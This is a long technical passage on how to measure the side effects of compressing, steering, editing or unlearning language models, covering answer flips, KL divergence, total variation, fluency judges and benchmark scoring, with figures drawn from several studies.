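Dutta and colleagues used answer flips to test compressed models. Among the chat models they tested on seven main benchmarks, the highest flip rate was 13.6%, for an 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B-chat on MMLU, where accuracy also fell by 2.4 percentage points. In other cases, answers flipped but accuracy did not change. A 4-bit version of the same model had exactly the original's accuracy on PIQA, although 6.1% of its answers had flipped. An 8-bit version of a large Cohere model also had the same accuracy as the original on the word problems of GSM8K, although 12.4% of its answers had flipped. Its accuracy stayed the same because about 6.2% of all answers had gone from right to wrong and just as many from wrong to right.

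This balance is surprising because a random change should do more harm than good. On a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and its second most probable. A small disturbance can change the answer when the margin is narrow but not when it is wide, and models tend to have narrower margins when they are wrong. For Llama-2-70B-chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong.

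That model originally answered 63% of the questions correctly. Compressing it to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers, which lowered accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points. It also changed 13.2% of its wrong answers, or 4.9% of all answers, and about half of these became right, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.8 points, although 5.65% of answers had flipped between right and wrong. More of the changed wrong answers became right than the one in three expected by chance, because the right option is often the model's second choice.

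Dutta and colleagues do not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%. These changes can matter for a safety edit, since one wrong dose of a medicine may be much more dangerous than another.

The researchers tested whether flips matter to users with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part dialogue tasks that GPT-4 scored out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43, and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU generally did worse. But one version of Llama-2-70B-chat lost 0.21 points even though only 0.26% of its MMLU answers had flipped, so some of the differences were probably noise in the scoring. Among the smaller models, some compressed versions scored higher than the original, including a 13-billion-weight model with 8.7% flips. The researchers also read answers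 from Llama-2-70B-chat and found that the 4-bit version ignored instructions more often and made more mistakes, though they acknowledge that this comparison was subjective. Flips are therefore a reasonable warning that a large model writes worse, but the evidence is too noisy to estimate how much worse from the flip rate.

### Why perplexity barely reacts

Dutta and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities that original and compressed models gave to each token of a text. The differences were spread roughly evenly around zero, as if compression had added symmetric noise. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability, and noise that is positive as often as negative averages out:

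average of (log p + noise) = average of log p + average of noise ≈ average of log p

Perplexity can stay the same even when a model's predictions change a lot. In one test, random noise was added to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B-chat. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level. At the highest level, KL divergence reached 5.67 nats, and the share of tokens in the text that the model would have picked itself fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

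The cancellation is exact only if the noisy values are not rescaled. A real model's probabilities must add up to one, but symmetric noise in their logarithms makes the total too large on average, because it raises some probabilities by more than it lowers others. Dividing by the total then lowers every probability. If the noise is unrelated to which token comes next, the average loss rises by exactly the average KL divergence. Random damage therefore raises perplexity, but a KL of 0.01 nats raises it by only 1%. This rise is easy to overlook, even though the same KL can mean that a noticeable share of the model's decisions has changed.

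### From distance to changed tokens

The size of that share depends on how KL relates to token flips. Felicio measured both, along with total variation, on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The disturbances included six kinds of rounding and pruning, removed layers and random noise in the weights. For copies of the same model tested on the same text, flips grew roughly with the square root of KL.

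The square root comes from how the two quantities respond to a small change. Suppose that, before the model turns scores into probabilities, an edit adds ε·u(v) to the score of each token v, where ε is small and u is a fixed function.

1. The gap between the scores of the two leading tokens changes by ε times a constant. Doubling ε doubles the change.
2. The top token flips only where the original gap is smaller than this change and the change favours the runner-up. Over a long text, the number of positions with a gap below some small limit is roughly proportional to that limit, so the flip rate grows in proportion to ε.
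3. KL is zero when ε is zero, and it can never be negative. It therefore starts at the bottom of a curve, where the slope is zero, and its first non-zero term is the squared one: KL ≈ ½ · ε² · Var(u), where Var(u) is the variance of the shifts, weighted by the original's probabilities.
4. So ε is proportional to √KL, and since the flip rate is proportional to ε, flip rate ≈ κ · √KL.

The relation held for KL values up to about 0.25 nats. The conversion factor κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At a KL of 0.01, multiplying κ by the square root of the KL (0.1) shows that the edited model has changed between 1.3% and 5.7% of its top tokens. That is between 4 and 17 tokens in a 300-token answer, and a developer can't narrow this range from the KL alone.

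Most of the variation in κ comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Two texts can both have an average KL of 0.01 but very different average square roots. If every token in the first text has a KL of 0.01, the square roots average 0.1. If one token in a hundred in the second text has a KL of 1 and the rest have none, the square roots average 0.01, and the text would have far fewer flips. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text, while solutions to GSM8K problems resemble the second, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the divergence falls on a few.

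Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to ε at every token, just as flips do. Felicio found a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, with 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29, so a total variation of 0.03 means roughly 3% of top tokens have changed. KL was accurate enough for comparing copies of one model on one text, where it ranked only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order by number of flips. When both the model and the text could differ, it misranked 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Felicio also made predictions in advance and tested them on programming tasks. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, while the prediction that all compression methods would follow a single KL curve failed for every model. On three further models the ratio mostly held, but for one it dropped to 0.91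 on code.

The ratio is a pattern observed in compressed models, and it is not guaranteed to hold. The only certainty is that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap in probability between the original model's two most likely tokens. The explanation for a ratio near one assumes that the disturbance shifts scores in no particular direction, as random noise would. Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction and unlearning targets particular content, so the explanation may not apply to either. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns that the results need checking there. When both models are available, counting flips takes no extra effort and is better than estimating them from a distance measure.

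The flip rate also misses some changes. If an edit multiplies all scores by the same factor, the model becomes more or less confident, but every top token stays the same. The flip rate is then zero even though total variation and KL are not.

Large shifts over the vocabulary do not always change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Qamar and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-weight model Teuken on PIQA, where the model chooses between two written solutions. Total variation was 0.56 at the point where the answer begins, but only 4.84% of answers flipped and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. The researchers prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase total variation. Much of the probability probably moved between openings that did not affect which solution the model chose. Whether 0.56 is alarming depends on whether the model will write its own answers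 or only choose between given ones.

### A different answer may be a better one

None of these distances shows whether a change was for the better. Felicio compares two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. The version made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the one made with Wanda gained 4.8. Two edits can change the same number of tokens but affect accuracy differently, because replacing "add" with "subtract" ruins a solution and replacing "so" with "therefore" does not.

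Nikolić and colleagues studied the problem in 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model for programming. They split answer flips into gains, where only the copy is right, and losses, where only the original is. On N questions, with V flips of which a fraction f are gains,

score of the copy = score of the original + V · (2f − 1) / N

Suppose the edited model's answers change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 60 of 1,000 questions. Its score stays the same if half of those changes are gains, and falls by 3 percentage points if only a quarter are.

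Across all the copies, those with a higher KL tended to have lower average scores on benchmarks for code, mathematics, instructions and tools. The rank correlation was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral copies closest to the original, however, it was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, neither statistically significant. The correlation across all copies came mainly from the badly damaged ones. Thirteen other versions of the test gave the same result, including some that used perplexity, longer texts or only the answer tokens.

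This result needs caution because the researchers drew the boundary of the "closest" group at a point where the correlation was no longer significant, so the weak correlation is partly a product of that choice. They therefore repeated the test on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But scores that close together leave little for any measure to predict, and with about 20 copies in each group the test could miss a moderate correlation. The finding is more convincing because, within the original groups, KL still predicted how many answers flipped, with correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, though it was of little use for predicting whether the change helped.

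A developer can use KL divergence to reject badly damaged models, but not to choose among edits that all stay close to the original. To choose among those, she needs questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and should report gains (wrong answers that became right) and losses (right answers that became wrong) separately. A paired significance test can then show whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

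### Distance inside the network

For steering, it is also possible to measure how far an edit moves the activations, before they have any effect on the output. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define such a measure. Let h be an activation before steering and x the same activation afterwards. If a direction f stands for some non-target feature, such as a topic or a tone, steering changes the activation's alignment with that feature by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all non-target features gives

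damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[f fᵀ]

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers estimate Σ from the model's activations. They run the model on 100,000 tokens of web text, scale each activation h to length one and average h hᵀ. A push counts for more in directions where ordinary activations are large. If the weight is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a push of length 0.2 causes damage of 0.04 along the first and 0.0004 along the second.

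This is nearly the opposite of how Ren, Song and colleagues explained collapse after model editing. In their explanation, a shift distorts the model most along directions where activations hardly vary. Each explanation may be right for its own case, since one study concerns steering and the other repeated changes to weights, but researchers have not settled which internal shifts are harmful.

The main evidence for the measure comes from tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues steered the model at many strengths and compared the measured damage with accuracy on six benchmarks, each reduced to 100 questions. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark.

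That result may reflect little more than strength. The data points come from two steering methods, each applied over a wide range of strengths, and stronger steering raises the damage and lowers accuracy at the same time. For one of the methods the connection is almost automatic. It adds λd to every activation at a given layer, where d is a fixed direction and λ is the strength, so x − h = λd and

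damage = λ² · dᵀΣd

The second factor is the same at every strength, so the measure is a constant times the squared strength, λ², unless the program rescales the activations afterwards. A correlation between λ² and accuracy only confirms that strong steering does harm, which developers already know.

A better test would hold the strength fixed and vary only the damage. The same paper comes close to this by comparing two methods that rotate activations until they reach a set alignment with the steering direction. One, called Slerp, takes the shortest route. The other, COAST, starts from Slerp's result and takes one step that lowers the damage without changing the alignment. If the measure captures something beyond strength, COAST should preserve more accuracy. These are the averages over all strengths:

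| Model | Six benchmarks, Slerp | Six benchmarks, COAST | GSM8K alone, Slerp | GSM8K alone, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 | 65.70 | 67.65 | 68.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 | 60.43 | 60.29 | 62.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 | 71.39 | 61.74 | 62.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 | 72.17 | 83.39 | 85.21 |

Across the six benchmarks, the methods differ by at most a third of a point, and each does better on two models. They score almost the same on Qwen, the model that produced the high correlations. COAST does better on GSM8K with all four models, which may mean that the measure captures some harm to multi-step reasoning, but the gains are small and each was measured on only 100 questions. A single step may also reduce the damage too little for a clear test. So far, the measure has passed the strength test, but there is only slight evidence that it can rank methods of equal strength.

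Other work also suggests that internal geometry is a weak guide to side effects. Ong and colleagues tested whether steering one behaviour shifts another mainly when the directions for the two are similar. Similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects they measured. Internal distances may help in designing an edit, but a developer still has to examine the model's outputs.

### Measuring distance after a safety edit

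Unlike compression, a safety edit is supposed to change how the model responds to prompts about its target. If a developer has made a model unlearn how to produce a toxin, a large distance from the original model on questions about that toxin is a sign of success. Only the distance on non-target prompts measures collateral damage.

Mixing the two kinds of prompt can make a careful edit and a careless one look the same. Suppose a tenth of the prompts concern the target:

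| | Total variation on target prompts | Total variation on non-target prompts | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| Edit B | 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.078 |

Edit A changed the model a great deal on the target prompts and little on the others. Edit B hardly changed it on the target prompts, but moved it nearly four times as far as A did on the others. The developer should sort the prompts into these two groups before running the test, because afterwards it would be tempting to label any prompt with a large change as part of the target.

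A distance is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of a familiar change, such as rounding the weights. In Felicio's experiments, the median KL was 0.0009 nats after rounding to 8 bits, 0.108 after rounding to 4 bits, and 0.340 after rounding to 3 bits. A developer can round the original model in the same way and measure the KL on her own non-target prompts. If the safety edit moves the model further than 4-bit rounding does, it has changed a lot that it was meant to leave alone. A smaller distance means the edit changed less overall, but a few changed tokens can still do serious harm.

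A low distance is much weaker evidence that a model is unchanged if the model was trained to keep that distance low. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) describes how to train a model to tolerate steering. The method adds steering vectors of random strength during training and penalises the KL divergence between the steered model and the original on a general set of questions and answers. Afterwards, steering did little harm on typical prompts but still had a strong effect on jailbreak prompts, which were unlike anything in the training set. The developers wanted steering to work on jailbreaks, but the result also shows that training for a low KL on one kind of prompt doesn't guarantee a low KL on another. If the same had happened on harmless questions about medicine or law outside the training set, a test on general questions would have missed the change.

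As with perplexity, the test prompts should differ in kind from the training text. For a model trained on short general questions, they might include long documents, code, other languages and multi-turn conversations. The developer should report the distance for each kind separately, because an average can hide a large shift in one of them.

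## Judging whether the output is fluent and coherent

A developer can check an edited model's open-ended writing by giving it and the original model the same prompts and comparing their answers. She can count repeated phrases with a short program, or have people or a judge model rate the text. Any of these methods will catch obviously broken text, but they are much less reliable at catching a decline in answers that still read well.

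### Counting repeated phrases

Research on model editing usually measures fluency by n-gram entropy, where an n-gram is a run of n words. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used it to look for repetition in text written after an edit with ROME or one of its rivals. For a given n,

H = −Σ f(k) · log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the share of the text's n-grams that consist of the phrase k. H is highest when every phrase occurs once, and 0 when the text is a single repeated word. The fluency score is a weighted average of H for pairs and triples of words. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), a later paper on model editing, gives triples twice the weight of pairs. With those weights, four texts of nine words score as follows:

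| Text | H for pairs | H for triples | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse checked his pulse and then called Anna" | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| The same nine words, shuffled | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| "good food good food good food good food good" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "medicine" nine times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last line resembles a real output. After KE, an older method, changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL began a passage about him normally but ended it by repeating "medicine" over and over.

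Entropy doesn't measure whether the words make sense, so the shuffled sentence scores as well as the original. The maximum score also rises with length, from 2.87 for nine words to about 6.6 for 100, so a developer should compare only texts of the same length.

In the ROME experiments, unedited GPT-2 XL had an entropy score of 626.6, which must be bits multiplied by 100. Models edited with ROME averaged 621.9, and those edited with KE averaged 586.6. KE produced loops like the one about medicine, but most of its outputs did not loop, so its average was only 6% below the original model's. The lowest scores came from edits that also had other serious faults. Plain fine-tuning made GPT-J give the new fact a higher probability than the old one in every case, but it cut entropy from 621.8 to 387.8 and spread the new fact to most neighbouring subjects.

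An even simpler measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Macocco and colleagues steered a small model towards the concept "carrot", and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. That sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Ten repetitions lower the ratio to 0.06. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the average ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average fluency score from a judge model. Perplexity, computed by an outside model, had a correlation of zero with that score.

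The high correlation suggests that the judge was mostly reacting to repetition, which was the main fault in these texts. The researchers doubt that the ratio is sensitive enough for methods that do subtler harm. They also suggest that developers of steering methods might try to maximise it. A high ratio would then no longer be good evidence of fluency, because a model can avoid repeating words by drifting between subjects.

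### Asking people

Human readers can notice faults that a count of phrases misses. In the ROME study, 15 volunteers compared text about 50 inserted facts from models edited with ROME and with a restrained form of fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but about 1.3 times as likely to find the fine-tuned model's text more fluent. The two methods' entropy scores were nearly the same (621.9 and 621.4). The researchers concluded that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their other measures did not detect.

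Human raters are slow and expensive, and comparing several methods at several strengths can produce tens of thousands of answers. Most steering studies therefore use a judge model to score the answers and ask people to check only a sample of the scores.

### The AxBench judges

Many of these studies take their judges from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that make a model write about a chosen concept. A judge model reads each answer three times, with different instructions, and gives three scores:

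| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept expression | concept absent | partly present | clearly present |
| Instruction relevance | unrelated to the instruction | minimally or indirectly related | clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | not fluent | noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | at most minor faults |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept score C, the relevance score I and the fluency score F:

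overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Suppose a developer steers a model towards the concept of the sea and asks it for a bread recipe. The model writes a fluent passage about waves that mentions flour once. The judge gives it 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, while an ordinary average would be 1.67.

If the passage doesn't mention baking, relevance is 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so the benchmark sets the overall score to 0. This is the value the formula approaches as relevance nears 0, whatever the other two scores are. For example, if C and F are 2 and I is a small value x, the overall score is 3x/(x + 1), which approaches 0 as x does. With I at 0, an ordinary average would still be 1.33, and a method could get that score by printing the word "sea" in well-formed sentences whatever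 the question.

The rule makes the overall score useful for comparing steering methods but a poor measure of collateral damage. An unedited model that answers every question perfectly without mentioning the sea has a concept score of 0, and so an overall score of 0. If steering raises the concept score to 2 but lowers the fluency and relevance scores from 2 to 1, the overall score rises from 0 to 1.2. To look for damage, a developer needs to compare the fluency and relevance scores separately with those of the original model.

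The overall score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers. Suppose half of a model's answers score 2, 2 and 0 and the other half score 0, 2 and 2. Every answer has an overall score of 0, but averaging each of the three scores across answers first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Yang and colleagues, who used these judges to compare 23 steering methods, compute the overall score for each answer before averaging.

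### How far to trust a judge model

*MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering, includes a small check of a judge model against a person. GPT-4o-mini and a postgraduate student scored the same 50 outputs under the same instructions, and their agreement was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

With so few outputs, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. The result suggests that the judge broadly tracked this one reader's opinion, but it doesn't show that the judge can separate two methods with close average scores. It is also weak evidence about rare mistakes. If a judge badly misread one output in 50 on average, more than a third of 50-output samples would contain no such mistake. Because this measure of agreement ignores constant shifts, a judge that scored every output too high by the same amount would do just as well.

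In a larger check, Macocco and colleagues adapted the AxBench instructions for a different judge model, OLMo2-32B, and scored 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced them. The judge's agreement with the human raters was mixed. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.78 for concept expression, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance. On fluency, the judge and the humans gave the same score to 85% of the outputs and differed by two points on only 15. All the human raters also scored a further 30 outputs, and kappa among them averaged 0.82 across the measures, well above the judge's agreement with them on fluency and relevance. These raters were colleagues who had designed the study, which may explain why they agreed so closely.

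In more than half of the one-point disagreements on relevance (176 cases), the human raters gave 1 and the judge gave 2, mostly because the model had merely elaborated on the instruction. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" defined the word "belief" without explaining any particular one. Such a consistent bias is more harmful than random error. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of answers, but a judge that scores stock definitions too highly will favour whichever edit produces more of them.

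Judges are also least reliable in the middle of the scale. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies models that write text by filling in gaps rather than from left to right, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores with the consensus of two people on 100 outputs drawn from every level of a five-point fluency scale. Claude agreed with the people on whether the sentiment was positive or negative for 99% of the outputs, but on fluency for only 73%. Where the fluency score was 3, they agreed on 55%.

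These checks justify using a judge to find broken text and large differences between methods, but not to rank methods whose scores differ by a tenth of a point. The judge's ratings are more useful if the developer hides which model wrote each answer, reports how many answers received each score as well as the average, and rates some answers from every score level by hand. The counts matter because a fall in average fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 could mean that one answer in five has become slightly awkward or that one in ten has become gibberish, and users would notice the gibberish much more.

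If the developer used the judge's scores to choose the edit's strength, she also needs fresh prompts for the final test. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method by overall score on their full set of English prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the scores at those strengths somewhat optimistic.

### Do coherent answers tend to be correct?

Fluency would be a more useful check if it also indicated whether the model had kept its abilities. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured both fluency and ability on the same answers. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a plain-English request into a steering edit. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour. It then searches a dictionary of features, which are interpretable directions in the model's activations, for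 those that differ between the two sets of examples, and changes their values while the model runs.

The researchers wrote 14 requests. Ten asked for innocuous behaviour, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, and four asked for behaviour relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading. They chose three questions at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, 171 in all, and had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B reason in writing before choosing an option. Each model answered every question for every request under four conditions: with no request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. Each model gave 9,576 answers in total. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour, each from 1 to 5.

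| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. Prompting did not reduce accuracy, though it hardly changed the 70B model's behaviour.

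The damage varied widely with the request. With Auto Steer, the 8B model still answered 60.8% of the questions correctly when asked to be concise, but only 32.2% when asked to be funny and 24.7% when asked to be educational, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of these losses may come from answers that lacked the required answer tag, which the researchers counted as wrong. They used only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. They also adapted their coherence scale from one for grading language learners' writing and did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

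Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and correctness was 0.30 for the 8B model and 0.31 for the 70B model. Coherence therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right (the correlation squared). Between 30% and 35% of answers with a coherence score near 1 were correct, compared with 70% to 90% of answers with a score of 5.

Judging by these figures, if average coherence across a large group of answers falls from 4.6 to 2.2, accuracy has very probably fallen too. In both models, the condition with the lowest coherence also had the lowest accuracy. But coherence isn't enough to predict whether a single answer is correct, since between a tenth and three tenths of the most coherent answers were wrong. The unsteered 8B model had an average coherence of 4.57 and still missed more than a third of the questions because it lacked the knowledge to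 answer them.

Even group averages can mislead when the differences are small. In the 8B model, coherence was 1.7 with the request to be educational and 1.4 with the request to be funny, but the educational answers were less often correct. The correlation also doesn't establish that the losses of coherence and correctness have the same cause. Sprejer and colleagues infer that steering disrupts the computation behind the reasoning as well as the wording. That would explain the pattern, but hard questions could also produce both muddled reasoning and wrong answers without any edit.

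### Damage in well-written answers

Incoherent output is a fairly good sign that the edit damaged the model, but fluent output is weak evidence that the model still works. AxBench instructs its fluency judge to ignore relevance, so an answer about the wrong subject can receive full marks. Scoring fluency and relevance separately is reasonable because a combined score would not show which had failed. But a study that reports only fluency will not detect that a model has stopped answering the question.

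The relevance score closes that gap but doesn't measure whether the output is true. The KE edit that made GPT-2 XL repeat "medicine" also led it to write that the physicist Robert Millikan had gone to medical school. That answer is fluent and on topic, so its being false wouldn't lower any of the three AxBench scores.

Refusals also tend to read well. When Macocco and colleagues gave an unedited Qwen3-8B the prompt "Tell a secret", it replied that it had no secrets to share. A short, grammatical refusal like this repeats no words and gives a fluency judge no reason to lower the score. If a safety edit has made a model refuse harmless questions, its average fluency may therefore stay the same or even rise. The researchers also tried replacing the relevance judge with a simpler measure of how similar the answer's meaning is to the prompt's. Such refusals scored high on this measure because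 they restate the request, but the relevance judge gave them low scores.

Stock replies are hard for a judge to spot one at a time, because each looks fine alone. A developer can find them by comparing the edited model's answers to different prompts with one another. Macocco and colleagues did this by converting each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaging the similarity between all pairs. If the average is much higher than for the original model, the edited model has begun to give much the same answer to every prompt.

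High fluency can also mean that the edit has done very little. In the same experiments, models trained to follow instructions kept fluency scores close to the maximum of 2 under steering but mostly failed to write about the chosen concept. Here too, edits can be compared fairly only when their effects on the target are similar.

Judges also sometimes give good answers low scores, though this is less common. The coherence scale that Sprejer and colleagues used gives higher scores for well-developed topics and smooth links between ideas, so a correct one-line answer could lose points for being short. If an edit makes a model terser, the judge may mistake the change in style for damage.

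### Gibberish that counts as forgetting

Broken output can improve an unlearned model's results, because most measures of forgetting count the absence of the old answer as success. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give an example from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget a tenth of the set, then asked what one author's parents did for a living. The original model answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. The unlearned model repeated the word "always" over and over.

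This output, a string of "always", scored 0.00, the best possible, on three standard measures. The first is the probability the model still assigns to the original answer. The second, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the original answer's wording reappears in the new one. The third compares the probabilities of true and false answers. A string of "always" shares no words with the original answer, and a model that writes it assigns that answer almost no probability. A model with random weights would probably pass the first two measures just as easily.

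Unlearning ideally produces a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Such a model would still write fluent English. Asked what the parents of an author in the forget set did for a living, it might reply that the author is unfamiliar or make up an occupation. Gibberish on target prompts is therefore unintended damage, and a developer who tests fluency only on non-target prompts will miss it.

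Li and colleagues added one judge that scores how natural each answer is from 0 to 5, whatever its content, and another that scores how far its meaning has moved from the original answer. Both are necessary. After a gentler method, negative preference optimisation, the same model was asked which language another author wrote in and replied "She mainly writes in English." The reply is natural, and the standard measures had fallen sharply (ROUGE-L went from 1.00 to 0.20), but it still states the fact that the model was supposed to forget.

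For their main comparison, the researchers followed OpenUnlearning and took the harmonic mean of general usefulness and fluency. As with AxBench, one very low score pulls down the combined score. A model with 0.7 for usefulness and 0.1 for fluency would get 0.175, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary average.

Some methods produce gibberish on target prompts almost by design. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, so its users may accept nonsense in reply to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous. Before the test, they should decide whether to accept such replies. They should also score those prompts separately, so that nonsense in reply to an ordinary question about vaccines still counts as damage.

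## Running capability benchmarks on the edited model

A capability benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. The developer asks the original and edited models the same questions and compares how many each gets right. Unlike a fluency score, a benchmark score shows directly whether the model can still do a task. The score depends on which questions the benchmark contains and how a program scores the model's output.

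### Scoring the options or the written answer

Answer scoring takes the model's choice from its probabilities, before it has written anything. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used it to run MMLU on steered models. Their program shows the model a question with four options, runs the model once, and records the score z that it gives to each of the letters A to D as the next token. It turns the four scores into probabilities,

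P(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

and counts the most probable letter as the answer. Some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, have whole sentences as options. For these, Raj averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and took the highest average.

In generation scoring, the model writes its answer. On GSM8K, for example, the model works through a word problem, and a program compares its final number with the correct one.

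Scoring a multiple-choice benchmark by comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters can miss a failure in the model's written answers. Suppose the original model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. After a bad edit, it gives 99.6% to the word "always" and splits the other 0.4% among the letters in the same proportions. A's share of the letters' total probability is still 90%, so the score doesn't change, even though the model would hardly ever write a letter.

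*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent to make Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, forget facts about ten famous people. The edited model's MMLU score fell only from 63.4% to 57.2%, but a judge model almost never rated its written replies above the original model's.

Written answers also give an edit more chances to do harm. If an edit causes an answer-ruining error in one step out of a hundred, it ruins 1% of one-step answers, about 10% of ten-step answers and 63% of hundred-step answers. A model that checks its work would do better. Steering also affects more tokens in a longer answer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, adds the vector at every position after the prompt and nowhere else. That may be a single position under answer scoring, but it is 150 positions in a 150-token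 solution. This may partly explain why Raj's steered models lost far more on GSM8K than on the multiple-choice tests.

A capable model can also get a low score because of how its answers are scored. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 26.45% on MMLU, about what guessing gives, while the base version scored 76.25%. The instruction-trained model probably still had the knowledge but scored low because it doesn't normally begin a reply with a bare letter. Steering then changed its score by less than one point, but we can't tell from this whether steering damaged the model, because a score already near chance has little room to fall.

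### Choosing the questions

A good set of benchmarks covers several abilities, because an edit can damage one before another. In the LLM-KICK tests of pruned models, recall of facts failed well before reading did. A developer needs at least one test each of recall, reading, mathematics and code, plus a test of long tasks if the model will work as an agent. Errors accumulate over many steps, so an edit that lowers a model's GSM8K score by two points could reduce its success on an hour-long programming task by much more.

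A benchmark is also most informative when the original model usually gets the questions right, but not easily. If the model gets nearly everything right by a wide margin, moderate damage will change few answers. Today's strongest models have largely solved both MMLU and GSM8K, so these tests can reveal only severe damage to them. If the questions are too hard, the original model's score is already close to chance and cannot fall much further.

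The number of questions sets the smallest loss that a developer can detect. If a share V of the answers flips between right and wrong in a test of N questions, and gains and losses roughly balance, the standard error of the change in score is about

√(V / N)

If 20% of answers flip between right and wrong after the edit, a test of 64 problems has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so the measured change in accuracy is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Raj's GSM8K test had 64 problems, which explains why an average loss of ten points was statistically clear in only a quarter of his settings. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the uncertainty would be about 2.4 points.

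An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. Suppose an edit cuts a model's score in medical genetics, one of MMLU's 57 subjects, from 80% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and leaves the other 56 unchanged. The average over subjects falls by just under one point (55/57). Some programs weight every question equally instead. Medical genetics has 100 of about 14,000 questions, so the overall score falls by only 0.4 points. Most developers would accept either loss without looking further.

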